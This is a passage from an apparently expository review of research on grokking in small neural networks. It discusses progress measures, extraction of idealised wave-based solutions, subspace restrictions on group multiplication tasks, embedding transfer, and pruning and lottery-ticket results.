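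- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training set after deleting only those waves. It rises when the network comes to depend on them for its training answers. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting a few waves should do them little harm.

A simplified example shows why these measures can change before test accuracy does. Suppose a memorising part of the network adds M to the score of the right answer on training sums, but to the score of one wrong answer on new sums. A wave part adds G to the score of the right answer on every sum. If M + G is always 12, training loss stays at 0.0007 while the other measures change:

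| M | G | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 4.73 | 0.00 | 12.00 | 0% |
| 9 | 3 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 6.02 | 0% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 2.21 | 0% |
| 5 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 100% |
| 0 | 12 | 0.00 | 4.73 | 0.00 | 100% |

Test accuracy jumps when G overtakes M, even if G has grown gradually. In the real network, test loss also stayed high until late in the run.

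### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases:

- In **memorisation**, up to about pass 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together. Restricted loss stays high, so the network is not yet using the key frequencies.
- In **circuit formation**, up to about pass 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. Training and test loss barely change, and the weight norm shrinks smoothly.
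- In **cleanup**, up to about pass 14,000, test loss drops suddenly. The weight norm falls sharply, and the weights become concentrated on a few frequencies as weight decay removes the memorised answers.

Four more runs, each started from different random weights, went through the same phases. All finished memorising by about pass 1,400, but the later phases began at different times.

The sudden rise in test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when the network learns the rule. Most of the learning happens during circuit formation, and cleanup then removes the memorised answers that were obscuring the rule. This is strong evidence against the idea that the network finds the solution by chance just before it generalises. Without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that in this set-up weight decay helps the circuit form as well as helping with cleanup.

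The same measurements show no sign of the solution at the end of memorisation. Waves too weak to affect the output would look the same as waves that do not exist, so restricted loss can't show whether circuit formation strengthens an existing solution or builds a new one.

These measures also depend on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such *progress measures* by analysing the finished mechanism and then going back to earlier stages. Someone watching the run as it happened would not know which five of the 56 frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues partly addressed this by removing each frequency in turn and taking the largest resulting loss. This method gave curves broadly similar to those for excluded loss without using the final frequencies, but it still assumed that waves were the right components to examine. None of their measures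 could predict when test accuracy would rise.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a preprint, reports the same early change in a larger set of runs, using versions of both measures on 29 transformers that grokked. On average, restricted loss was halfway through its change about 1,970 steps before grokking, and excluded loss about 1,030 steps before. Both figures varied by about 650 steps between runs.

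### When progress measures give little warning

Restricted loss is less informative on the task used in the preprint *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026). The network receives two whole numbers and has to classify them as matching (both even or both odd) or not. An adapted version of restricted loss began to fall only about 50 passes before test loss did. This is a very small part of the delay, since in one typical run the network fitted its training set at pass 375 and reached 95 per cent test accuracy at pass 9,625.

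Lin and Wang found an earlier change by briefly raising or lowering weight decay during training and recording how much sooner or later the network generalised. In the same run, adjustments before about pass 5,000 had no consistent effect. From about pass 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalise sooner, and larger decreases made it generalise later. Test accuracy was still at chance when this effect appeared. Across 30 runs, the weight norm stayed within about 4 per cent of its value at memorisation throughout this period, so a slow fall in the norm doesn't explain the change.

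They also compared the solutions that disturbed and undisturbed networks reached. After an early disturbance, a high-loss region often separated the two solutions, so a network with weights halfway between them would do badly on new examples. After a later disturbance, the path between them had low loss. The route to a solution therefore seems to be fixed long before the network generalises. Sparse parity and modular addition showed the same general pattern, though on modular addition the high-loss regions were small well before the effects of weight decay became consistent.

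These results show that a flat progress measure is weak evidence that nothing important has changed. They don't show that the features exist early, because a network can be on course to reach a solution it doesn't yet contain.

### Refitting the output layer

A more direct test is to check whether the hidden neurons already provide enough information to solve new sums. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did this in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (preprint, October 2026), without using the final frequencies or assuming that the features were waves. At different points in training, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons' outputs, using only the training sums. They used ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. They never put the new layer into the network.

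In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, the new output layer reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 training steps before the network did. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the network's own accuracy on those sums rose from zero to above 90 per cent. It answered every training sum correctly throughout this period, and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent.

The hidden features also changed considerably. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured the share of variation in the neurons' outputs that depended only on a + b, and found that it rose from about 2 to 12 per cent. Even an ideal network of squaring neurons reaches only 40 per cent, because squaring also produces unwanted terms.

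This experiment is the clearest evidence that useful features exist before test accuracy rises. The features improved first, and the network's own output layer took thousands more steps to use them well. The timing may differ in ordinary training, because Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used large initial weights and an unusual update rule. Apart from weight decay, each update had a fixed length however small the gradient was, so the weights could keep moving even when the loss was almost flat.

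The preprint *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also reports gradual change in the network's internal representation. Its measure improved throughout training on several tasks and types of network.

### Extracting a solution from a memorising network

In the preprint *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (March 2026) makes the stronger claim that much of the solution is already in the weights when memorisation ends. Swaroop trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 97, and replaced up to 30 per cent of the training labels with random wrong answers. This label noise makes generalising harder, because a network can fit the wrong labels only by memorising them. Swaroop ran the experiment 15 times at each noise level.

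Each neuron has one set of incoming weights for a, another for b, and a set of outgoing weights. In networks that had grokked, the incoming weights were close to square waves, with values near 0.45 for about half the numbers and near −0.45 for the rest. A square wave consists of a cosine wave plus weaker waves at odd multiples of its frequency. This may explain why He and colleagues found small waves at multiples of the main frequency in their ReLU neurons.

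The phases of these waves were also related. If the waves for a and b have phases φ_a and φ_b, the wave in the outgoing weights has a phase of about

φ_out = φ_a + φ_b.

A neuron's output phase should equal the sum of its input phases, φ_a and φ_b, so input phases of 40 and 75 degrees should give an output phase of 115 degrees. When φ_a and φ_b are equal, this relation gives the alignment that makes waves grow fastest in He and colleagues' equations. The relation held almost exactly for neurons with one strongly dominant frequency, even in noisy networks that never generalised.

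Swaroop used it to build an idealised network from each trained one, in four steps:

1. Split each neuron's incoming weights for a into waves, and record the frequency of the strongest.
2. Record the neuron's three phases: one from each set of incoming weights and one from the outgoing weights.
3. Replace the incoming weights with square waves and the outgoing weights with a cosine wave, using the recorded frequency and phases.
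4. Make every wave the same size and remove the neurons' bias terms.

For example, a neuron with frequency 3 and an input phase of 40 degrees gets a new weight of +1 for the number j if cos(3 × 360° × j/97 − 40°) is positive, and −1 if it is negative. For j = 10 the angle is about 71 degrees, so the weight is +1, and for j = 20 it is about 183 degrees, so the weight is −1.

The table shows accuracy on unseen sums for the trained networks and the idealised versions. "At memorisation" means when training accuracy first reached 99 per cent.

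| Wrong labels | Trained network, at memorisation | Idealised version | Trained network, at the end | Idealised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The first row is more relevant than the 95.8 per cent result to whether the solution exists before grokking, because its networks went on to generalise. The 95.8 per cent accuracy came from networks that reached only 0.40 per cent themselves. Swaroop trained those networks until their accuracy had not improved for 50,000 steps, so the result concerns networks that never grok.

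An accuracy of 0.00 per cent is below the 1 per cent expected from random guessing. Similarly, in the earlier example with sums modulo 7, lazy training gave the right answer the lowest score.

### How much comes from the trained weights

The idealised networks contain much that the trained networks had not learned. Swaroop supplied the wave shapes, gave all the neurons equal strength, and discarded every weaker wave. This procedure does by hand much of what weight decay had to do in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where it removed the unwanted components during cleanup.

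A network that Swaroop built without training shows how powerful these additions are. It used frequencies spread evenly over the possible range, random input phases, and output phases set to φ_a + φ_b. With 256 neurons, it reached 98.5 per cent accuracy. Almost any even mix of frequencies and input phases will therefore work, and training mainly has to set the relation between each neuron's input and output phases.

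The neurons' output phases don't have to be very accurate. An error of 40 degrees in a neuron's output phase reduces its average contribution to the right answer by only 23 per cent, since cos 40° is about 0.77. The errors also tend to cancel across 256 neurons. An accuracy of 85 per cent can therefore come from a weak tendency in the phases, and does not mean the network had learned 85 per cent of the solution.

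When Swaroop replaced the idealised wave sizes and bias terms with the trained values, accuracy at memorisation fell from 85.2 to 55.2 per cent. The same change made almost no difference to networks that had grokked.

Swaroop also examined the weights at memorisation in three runs without label noise, scoring each neuron's periodicity by comparing its strongest wave with the average wave. Random weights typically score between 2 and 3, and the neurons that Swaroop calls "structured" score above 7.5. At memorisation, the average score was 2.57 and no neuron was structured. By the end of training, about 233 of the 256 neurons were structured.

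However, some faint structure had formed in the hidden layer by the time of memorisation. In 16 per cent of neurons, the strongest waves in all three sets of weights had the same frequency. With 48 possible frequencies, even the two sets of incoming weights would agree by chance in only about 2 per cent of neurons.

This low rate of agreement raises a question about how the phases were extracted. Swaroop describes taking each phase from the strongest wave in its own set of weights, but phases of waves with different frequencies can't be combined this way. Only about 41 neurons had matching frequencies, and even an ideal network with 64 neurons reached 44 per cent. To reach 85 per cent, Swaroop presumably read all three phases at the frequency of the strongest wave in the weights for *a*.

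### Missing controls

Swaroop's only reported control applied the extraction to completely random weights, and the accuracy was about 1 in 97, which is chance. The extraction therefore does not produce the right answers by itself, and the phase relation must come from training. Untrained networks also have random weights, so the control suggests that the relation is absent at initialisation, but Swaroop does not report applying the extraction to the networks' own initial weights or to shuffled weights.

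A more important missing control would train only the output layer and leave the hidden neurons random. The phase relation can arise in such a network too. If all answers start with equal scores, the first step of gradient descent raises a neuron's outgoing weight for answer c when the neuron responds more strongly than average to training sums with that answer. Suppose the neuron squares its input and has incoming weights u(a) and v(b). On the complete addition table, its average response to sums with answer c is a constant plus

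(2/p) × Σ u(a) v(c − a),

where the sum runs over all values of a. An operation of this kind, called a convolution, multiplies the sizes of two waves with the same frequency and adds their phases. The outgoing weights therefore acquire the phase φ_a + φ_b at every frequency, even though u and v are random.

With ReLU neurons and 30 per cent of the table, the relation would be only approximate, but the extraction works with approximate phases. The extraction might therefore give high accuracy for a network in lazy training, which had learned no features in its hidden layer and might never generalise. The matching frequencies show that Swaroop's hidden neurons had changed somewhat by the end of memorisation, but without this control it's unclear how much of the 85 per cent comes from that change and how much from fitting the output layer to random waves.

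The extraction can also miss a solution, because it works only when the network uses the method the researcher assumes. Networks with tanh neurons, which use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU, reached 99.6 per cent test accuracy, but their idealised versions performed at chance even after grokking. Their phases followed a different relation, in which some output waves were shifted by half a turn.

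### Present at initialisation, or only later

None of these experiments finds a working solution at initialisation. Random weights contain waves of every frequency, and some start with an advantage, but Swaroop's control suggests that their phases are not yet coordinated. Nanda and colleagues speculated that circuits begin as lottery tickets, but their progress measures can't test this because they detect no sign of the solution during memorisation.

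Swaroop's networks contain some ingredients of the solution by the end of memorisation. A researcher who already knows the wave method can turn them into an accurate network, but the trained network can't use them to answer new sums. This fits Tian's description of nearly random hidden neurons at this stage better than it fits He and colleagues' finding that every neuron already had a leading frequency. However, the three studies used different training settings. Swaroop's result supports the weaker version of the selection hypothesis only if a faint wave in nearly random weights counts as a feature.

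The evidence is much stronger for a later point in the delay. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the key waves were contributing to the training answers long before test accuracy rose. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks, ordinary regression on the training set could already find a general solution in the hidden features. Training had changed those features substantially by then, so their presence before test accuracy rose is compatible with either selecting or building.

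Having the right structure is also not enough for a network to generalise. With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, the test accuracy of Swaroop's idealised networks rose from 67.6 to 95.8 per cent between memorisation and the end of training, while that of the trained networks stayed below 1 per cent. The phase relation kept getting stronger, but the memorised answers persisted.

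## Does the search set the length of the delay?

Even if a structure appears before test accuracy rises, the time taken to find it may not explain the delay. To test whether it does, researchers have to move a network closer to the solution and see whether the delay shrinks, which requires knowing where training is heading. In the preprint *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang calculate this before training begins, for tasks in which a network completes the multiplication table of a group.

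### Completing a group's multiplication table

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The integers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p.

The preprint's main example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which Power and colleagues also used in 2022. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Swapping the first two letters of ABCDE and then the second and third gives BCADE. The same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE, so order matters, unlike in addition.

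The full table has 14,400 entries. Jeong and colleagues trained on 40 per cent of them and tested on the other 8,640. Their network gives each rearrangement one embedding for when it comes first and another for when it comes second, and passes both to a single layer of ReLU neurons. In all 20 ordinary runs, the network fitted its training set by step 390. The median run reached 95 per cent test accuracy at step 64,050, the fastest at 27,600 and the slowest at 160,500.

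### Computing the destination

Each coordinate of an embedding is a list of 120 numbers, one for each rearrangement. In modular addition, such a list splits into waves of different frequencies. In other groups, the counterparts of frequencies are irreducible representations, called "blocks" in the preprint. A block assigns a square matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Each matrix entry, read across all 120 rearrangements, gives a list of 120 numbers, and a block of d × d matrices gives d² independent lists. The group has seven blocks, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the squares of these sizes add up to 120.

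The right subspace is the part of this 120-dimensional space that belongs to a faithful and complete choice of blocks.

A choice is faithful if it distinguishes every other element from the identity. The sign block is not faithful, because it assigns +1 to all 60 rearrangements made from an even number of swaps, including the identity, and −1 to the rest.

A choice is complete if the embedding can use every dimension of each chosen block. The exact solution multiplies the matrices of the two inputs. Each entry of the product combines several entries from both matrices, so a missing entry removes terms from the calculation.

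The smallest faithful blocks have 4 × 4 matrices and therefore fill 16 dimensions. One of them has a simple description. Take the 25 yes-or-no questions of the form "does this rearrangement move object 2 to place 4?" and subtract the average from each list of answers. Because every object goes to exactly one place, only 16 of the lists are independent, and together they span the subspace. To project an embedding onto it, multiply each coordinate by a 120 × 120 table whose entry for rearrangements x and y is

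(m − 1)/30,

where m is the number of objects that x and y send to the same place. Nothing in this table depends on a trained network.

The solution in this subspace resembles the sum of cosines in modular addition. A candidate's score is the number of objects that it and the right answer send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2.

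Jeong and colleagues also prove that any subspace that respects the symmetries of the multiplication table must consist of whole blocks. Only two such subspaces are faithful and of minimum size, the one described above and a version multiplied by the sign, so they call the destination "essentially unique". For addition modulo 113, however, all 56 frequencies tie, so the same rule is much less useful for predicting where training will end. The theorem is also about the task, and it does not show that gradient descent must reach one of these subspaces.

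### Starting in the right subspace

When Jeong and colleagues projected the embeddings onto the 16-dimensional subspace at every step, the median grokking step fell from 64,050 to 150. The delay disappeared in all 20 runs. The restricted network generalised even without weight decay. Similar restrictions removed the delay on twelve groups with up to 720 elements and in transformers with one to twelve layers.

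Part of this effect could come from preventing memorisation, since a network restricted to a random subspace never fitted its training set. But a single projection at initialisation, which left the embeddings free afterwards, also led to generalisation within 240 to 270 steps. Limiting embeddings to 48 or fewer dimensions, without fixing which ones, led to generalisation no sooner than with ordinary embeddings, and half a block never led to grokking.

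A graded version of the experiment gives more information about timing. The alignment of an embedding is the share of its squared size that lies in the right subspace. Random embeddings have an alignment of about 0.133, or 16/120. Jeong and colleagues rotated initial embeddings to raise this share without changing their norm. They had written down five possible formulas in advance, and the best fit was

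grokking step = t₀ + C × α₀^(−p),

where α₀ is the initial alignment and t₀, C and p are fitted constants. In the main set of runs p was 3.2. Ignoring t₀, doubling the alignment therefore divides the time by about nine. Fitted to the rotated runs alone, the formula predicted a median of 63,158 steps for ordinary runs, within 1.4 per cent of the measured value. Rotating by the same amounts towards a random 16-dimensional subspace made no measurable difference.

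One process that would produce this formula is growth that speeds up with size. If alignment grows as

dα/dt = kα^(p+1),

the time to reach a threshold α* is (α₀^(−p) − α*^(−p))/(kp), which has the fitted form. Ordinary exponential growth would instead make the delay fall with the logarithm of α₀, and a logarithmic formula was one of the four that fitted worse. But Jeong and colleagues did not establish that alignment follows such an equation, and a second set of runs gave p = 4.4, for which doubling the alignment would divide the time by about 21.

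### Removing every faithful block

If the embedding can use only unfaithful blocks, the network cannot tell some inputs apart, and we can find its best possible accuracy by counting. With only the sign, the network can work out whether the answer is even or odd but must then guess among 60 rearrangements, so its accuracy over the whole table cannot exceed 1/60.

Jeong and colleagues tested 163 such restrictions across different groups and tasks. Accuracy levelled off close to the predicted ceiling, with a relative gap that averaged 3 per cent and never exceeded 20 per cent. In one version of the permutation experiment, all ten networks answered exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs correctly, the number calculated beforehand.

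This prediction is accurate, but it is weak evidence about the delay. Removing every faithful block from this task leaves only two of the 120 dimensions, and no learning method could recover the lost information. The result does not show that a network needs the 16-dimensional subspace in particular, because the blocks with 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 matrices are also faithful. The preprint acknowledges that this test confirms the ceiling but not the search.

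### What ordinary networks do during the delay

In the ordinary runs, Jeong and colleagues used the blocks only for measurement. They split the network's scores into a part with group structure and a remainder. The remainder's early accuracy matched what the network had memorised. At step 10,000, the sign block supplied 96 per cent of the structured part. So for much of the delay, the most visible structure in the output could not solve the task.

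One of the two 16-dimensional blocks was growing at the same time, which someone looking only at the largest component would have missed. That block eventually overtook the sign block, whose absolute size barely changed. Shortly afterwards, the memorised part vanished and test accuracy finished rising. This looks more like slow growth of a useful component than a search in which the network tries and discards candidates.

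The embeddings' median alignment with the subspace was 0.545 at the grokking step and 0.905 at the end of training. Eight of the 20 runs ended with an alignment between 0.33 and 0.58 and still generalised fully. The embeddings therefore moved towards the subspace without help, but the networks did not need full alignment to generalise.

The same block won in all 20 runs, whichever of the two was stronger at the start. This is evidence against the idea that random differences in initial strength decide the winner, as they partly did for the frequencies that Ding and colleagues studied. Jeong and colleagues do not know why this block wins.

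A large enough early advantage can still change which block wins. Raising the initial alignment with the other block to 0.15 made that block win in three of ten runs, and raising it to 0.18 made it win in all ten. Random initialisation rarely produces such a lead. With 128 embedding coordinates, for example, a block's share would typically vary by about 3 per cent of its value, whereas 0.18 is 35 per cent above the average.

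### Changing the embeddings during training

An embedding could move towards the right subspace as a side effect of some other process that sets the delay. To test this, Jeong and colleagues stopped ordinary runs at step 5,000, rotated the embeddings towards the subspace and resumed training. The rotation shortened the delay in all five runs, by a median factor of 2.2. Resuming without a rotation reproduced the original run exactly. The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.4, as expected if the network had already covered part of the distance.

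Rotating in the opposite direction pushed the alignment below its chance level, but the networks restored it within 1,400 steps and were not delayed. If alignment alone measured the remaining distance, the rotation should have delayed them considerably. Some other property of the weights must preserve progress that the alignment does not measure.

Increasing the power of the random gradient noise a hundredfold changed the delay by a factor of only 1.10, which counts against the idea that the network wanders at random until it finds a solution. Across the experiments that varied noise and weight decay, the delay ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps, and weight decay accounted for most of that range. When the embeddings were restricted to the right subspace, the same changes moved the grokking step by only 130 steps. Weight decay therefore mainly affects how long the embedding takes to form.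 This is compatible with the weight-norm view, in which the speed of the change also depends on weight decay.

The search can set the time of generalisation, but the delay also depends on how soon the network memorises. When the optimiser was changed to use mini-batches, so that each update used only part of the training set, ordinary networks fitted the training set and generalised almost together. Measured in passes through the data, the search was about 40 times faster and memorisation about three times slower. If those factors are applied to the original figures, memorisation would come at about 1,200 passes and generalisation at about 1,600. Part of the faster search may reflect the larger number of updates in each pass. The right subspace still made generalisation 74 times as fast under this optimiser, although there was no longer a delay to remove.

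### Why this is only partial evidence for selection

The rotations and their random control are strong evidence that forming a suitable embedding takes up most of the delay on these group tasks. They do not show that the network forms it by choosing among features it already has. A random embedding has 13 per cent of its squared size in the right subspace only because that subspace has 16 of the 120 dimensions. The change that follows is selection when described in terms of blocks but building when described in terms of neurons, as with the waves in modular addition.

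A low-dimensional subspace is also different from a sparse set of features. Every neuron in a network could respond to some combination of the same 16 dimensions, and none would have to become inactive. The result therefore doesn't extend Merrill and colleagues' finding that six or eight neurons come to dominate the network's predictions on sparse parity.

The restricted network also starts with information that ordinary training has to learn from examples. Grokked tickets have a similar advantage, but their masks come from a finished training run, while the right subspace comes from the group itself and contains no information about a particular network. Kumar and colleagues' account, in which poor initial features cause the delay, also implies that suitable features would remove it.

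### Other ways to supply structure

Other researchers have shortened the delay by giving the network structure from different sources. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, trained a small network first and used its embedding to initialise a larger one. Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, a preprint, copied parts of a transformer trained on a + b modulo 113 into one learning 2a + b. Howe, in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, added a training objective that pulls together the internal representations of sums with the same answer.

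| Study | What the network receives | Time to generalise without it | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | Embeddings restricted to the right subspace | 64,050 steps | 150 steps |
| Xu and colleagues | Embedding from a smaller network | About 10,000 passes | About 1,000 passes |
| Jia | Embedding from a related task | 27,950 steps | 4,221 steps |
| Jia | All parts from a related task | 27,950 steps | 1,058 steps |
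| Howe's first preprint | Full-strength objective that groups equal sums | 19,950 passes | 24,400 passes |

Jia's figures are averages over 12 runs, each limited to 30,000 steps. Only two of the 12 runs without transfer generalised within that limit, so their true average was higher than the reported one.

Xu and colleagues' method uses no knowledge of the solution and no extra training data. For the result in the table, they took the embedding from a small network when it first reached 30 per cent test accuracy on addition modulo 113. An eight-layer transformer that started from this embedding generalised with little delay. Training both networks took about a fifth as long in total as training the transformer from scratch.

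But the small network also had a delay before it generalised. Xu and colleagues transferred embeddings from different points in its training, and the larger network reached near-perfect accuracy with little delay only if the small one had already begun to generalise. Their method moves the search to the smaller network, where it takes much less computation.

Xu and colleagues studied a simpler task, using inputs with 80,000 entries. The label was the product of the first two entries and the rest were weak noise, so this is a sparse parity task with k = 2. A network with three neurons can't exceed 75 per cent accuracy here, because an exact solution needs a fourth. Its neurons still picked out the two relevant entries. Given this three-dimensional summary of the input, a wide network provably learns the task in one step under suitable conditions.

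Other parts of the network besides the embedding can also carry useful structure. In the one-layer transformers that Jia studied, copying only the output layer reduced the average to 2,596 steps, fewer than when only the embedding was copied. When everything except the embedding was copied, training took 1,158 steps, almost as few as when everything was copied. But in two-layer transformers, leaving out the embedding removed most of the early gain. The time needed to form an embedding may therefore be only one part of the search, and its share may depend on the network.

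These transfers also depended on weight norm. Jia rescaled every copied part to the norm of the random weights it replaced. Without rescaling, networks given only the copied embedding took an average of 18,033 steps instead of 4,221.

### Which structure helps, and by how much

Howe's experiments separate the effect of the added structure's content from the effect of adding an objective. Howe trained one-layer transformers on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 97, using the same objective each time but grouping the examples differently. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), a second preprint, added two groupings to the original three. The runs in the table lasted up to 50,000 passes, and speed-ups compare runs with the same random start.

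| Examples grouped by | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Same a + b modulo 97 | 22 of 30 | 1.25 times at full strength |
| Same a − b modulo 97 | 14 of 15 | None |
| Same two numbers in either order | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times |
| Similar size of a and of b | 1 of 15 | None |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | None |

All ten ordinary runs generalised, so even the correct grouping made success less reliable. It produced the fastest run of the first study, at 2,000 passes instead of 5,500, but at lower strengths it slowed the median run. Grouping by a + b or a − b requires periodic features, and most of those runs succeeded. Grouping by size or at random requires other features and usually prevented generalisation within the limit. This shows that an unsuitable objective can block the solution, but not that ordinary networks spend the delay searching for the right features.

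The most surprising result came from grouping only (a, b) with (b, a). This grouping specifies neither the answer nor any frequency, yet it worked better than grouping by correct answers. A network may therefore not need to be given the solution to reach it sooner. Howe also found that the correct grouping worked best when applied briefly and early. Applying it only during the first 2,000 passes gave a median speed-up of 2.7 times, compared with 2.1 times for the next 2,000. The rotations in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* also had more effect when applied earlier.

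The largest speed-up in the first preprint, a median of 8.6 times, came from combining the correct grouping with a fixed weight norm of 45. Howe later found that ordinary training was just as fast at about that norm, so the extra objective did not account for the speed. The objective did make the choice of norm less important. For every 10 units above the best value, ordinary training became at least 31 times slower, while training with the objective became 1.22 times slower. These estimates come from three runs at each norm.

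### Whether earlier structure means earlier generalisation

If the time needed to form structure sets the length of the delay, networks that become organised sooner should generalise sooner even without intervention. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) tested this in 180 two-layer transformers, on modular multiplication and six finite groups. To measure organisation, Sivasankar averaged each hidden neuron's output over all inputs with the same answer, found the neuron's strongest block, and recorded how many neurons shared the same strongest block. A network counts as synchronised once this number stays above a threshold for 500 steps.

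Synchronisation time was only weakly related to grokking time, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.18. The correlation was 0.53 on the rearrangements of five objects, but this was not significant after correcting for the nine tasks tested. Synchronisation often came before generalisation, but memorisation did so in every run that grokked, and by a wider average margin. An early change in a measure is therefore weak evidence that the measure tracks the cause of generalisation.

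In an earlier version of this preprint, Sivasankar called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking. Sivasankar withdrew that claim because the experiment behind it changed weight decay after synchronisation and never changed synchronisation itself. The current version has no experiment that changes synchronisation either, so it gives no estimate of how much the delay would shorten if synchronisation happened earlier.

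The weak correlation suggests that how quickly structure forms explains little of the difference between ordinary runs. It doesn't directly contradict the rotation experiments, because the measure ignores the sign block on the rearrangement task and, on every task, leaves out the memorised answers, which may take a varying amount of time to fade. The formula based on initial alignment predicts the typical delay well, but it can't account for the spread between ordinary runs either. Ordinary networks all start with an alignment close to 0.133, yet the slowest run in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* took almost six times as long to generalise as the fastest.

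## Do the results hold outside small artificial tasks?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small networks learning rules that researchers already knew, often with settings chosen to produce a long delay. If selection is a general part of training, it should also happen in runs that generalise without a long delay and in networks large enough to handle photographs and text.

### One task, two kinds of training

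Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared runs with and without a long delay. They trained the same network on the same data with the same weight decay, and changed only the size of the initial weights. Large initial weights produced grokking, and small ones produced what they call steady learning. They counted a run as grokking if it took more than twice as long to generalise as to fit the training set. This standard is easy to meet, since a run that fitted the training set after 100 passes and generalised after 201 would qualify.

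One of the two tasks was addition modulo 113, with 70 per cent of the sums used for training. Grokking began at about 0.4 times the usual size of the initial weights. In the other task, the network sorted 300 snapshots from the Ising model of magnetism into ordered and disordered states. Each snapshot is a 16 by 16 grid of spins that point up or down. Grokking began at about three times the usual size of the initial weights. Roughly a tenth of the snapshots came from temperatures so close to the transition that no physical quantity reveals their label, so a network with near-perfect training accuracy must have memorised them.

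In the addition task, Manning-Coe and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's weights were concentrated on a few wave components. Their score is 1/n when n components are equally strong, so a neuron with equal parts sine and cosine of one frequency scores 0.5. The average was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. In the Ising task, the useful feature was the energy, which rises with the number of neighbouring spins that point in opposite directions. Neurons in the last hidden layer generally tracked the energy almost perfectly after either kind of training, but in three of the grokking runs many tracked the sum of the spins instead.

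Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that grokking and steady learning lead to the same features. Part of this agreement comes from the design of the Ising task, because they deliberately included snapshots that cannot be classified correctly from the sum of the spins. Their scores also measure only the kind of feature, so a grokking run and a steady run on addition could have learned different frequencies.

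Neurons can settle on single frequencies in a run with little or no delay, so selection (or building) doesn't require a long delay. Large initial weights might slow selection down, or they might delay generalisation in some other way. Comparing finished networks can't show which of these happens.

### How compressible the networks are

If grokking were a special process that picks out a small subnetwork, grokked networks should be easier to prune than others. Manning-Coe and colleagues tested this by removing the smallest weights from every layer, a few more each time, and measuring test accuracy without retraining. They plotted accuracy against the share of weights removed and took the area a under the curve. Compressibility is then

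c = 1/(1 − a).

A network that kept perfect accuracy until it had lost 80 per cent of its weights, and then failed completely, would have a = 0.8 and c = 5.

Steady learning produced the most compressible networks on addition. In that regime, smaller initial weights gave more compressible networks with a higher training loss. Among the grokking runs, initial weight size made no significant difference. With small initial weights and ten times the usual weight decay, Manning-Coe and colleagues could remove 95 per cent of a network's weights and lose only 5 per cent of its accuracy.

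This advantage disappeared when the batch size was increased from 64 to 200, and it never appeared in the Ising task. The finding about shared features also did not hold for the most compressible networks, whose concentration scores fell to nearly a tenth of the usual value. A network can therefore have very few important connections without having a few clean frequencies. One kind of sparsity is poor evidence of the other, and neither is specific to grokking.

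The two tasks also differed during the delay. On addition, neurons became more concentrated on single frequencies while test accuracy stayed flat, as in the circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues described. On the Ising task, the neurons' match with the energy did not improve until the network generalised. For much of the delay in this task, the weights moved almost straight towards zero, as happens when weight decay shrinks them all in proportion.

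In a ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking every weight by the same factor never changes which answer gets the highest score. Shrinking alone therefore would not have improved such a network's answers, but it could have allowed the features to change later, as in the theorem of Lyu and colleagues. The measure would have missed any useful feature other than the energy, but the Ising result still fits the weight-norm view better than the idea that the network searches for features throughout the delay.

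### Lottery tickets in larger networks

The original evidence that a good subnetwork is present at initialisation came from small networks and did not carry over to larger ones. Frankle and colleagues applied the original procedure, which resets the remaining weights to their initial values, to ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising photographs from the ImageNet collection. The subnetwork reached 73.7 per cent accuracy, 2.4 percentage points below the full network. The same connections with new random weights reached 73.4 per cent, and randomly chosen connections reached 73.1 per cent. Neither the chosen connections nor their initial weights gave much advantage.

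The procedure worked when they instead reset the weights to their values from early in training, a step called rewinding. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) had reported that rewinding ResNet-50 to a point 4.4 per cent of the way through training allowed a subnetwork with 30 per cent of the weights to match the full network. Another image network, SqueezeNet, could not learn at all after pruning if it was rewound to too early a point.

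Frankle and colleagues explain the difference by how sensitive training is to chance. Networks usually see their training examples in random order, and image networks often see randomly altered copies of them. To measure the effect of this noise from step k onwards, they used the following test:

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Finish training each copy with a different random order and different random alterations.
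3. Move in a straight line from the final weights of one copy to those of the other, and measure the error along the way.
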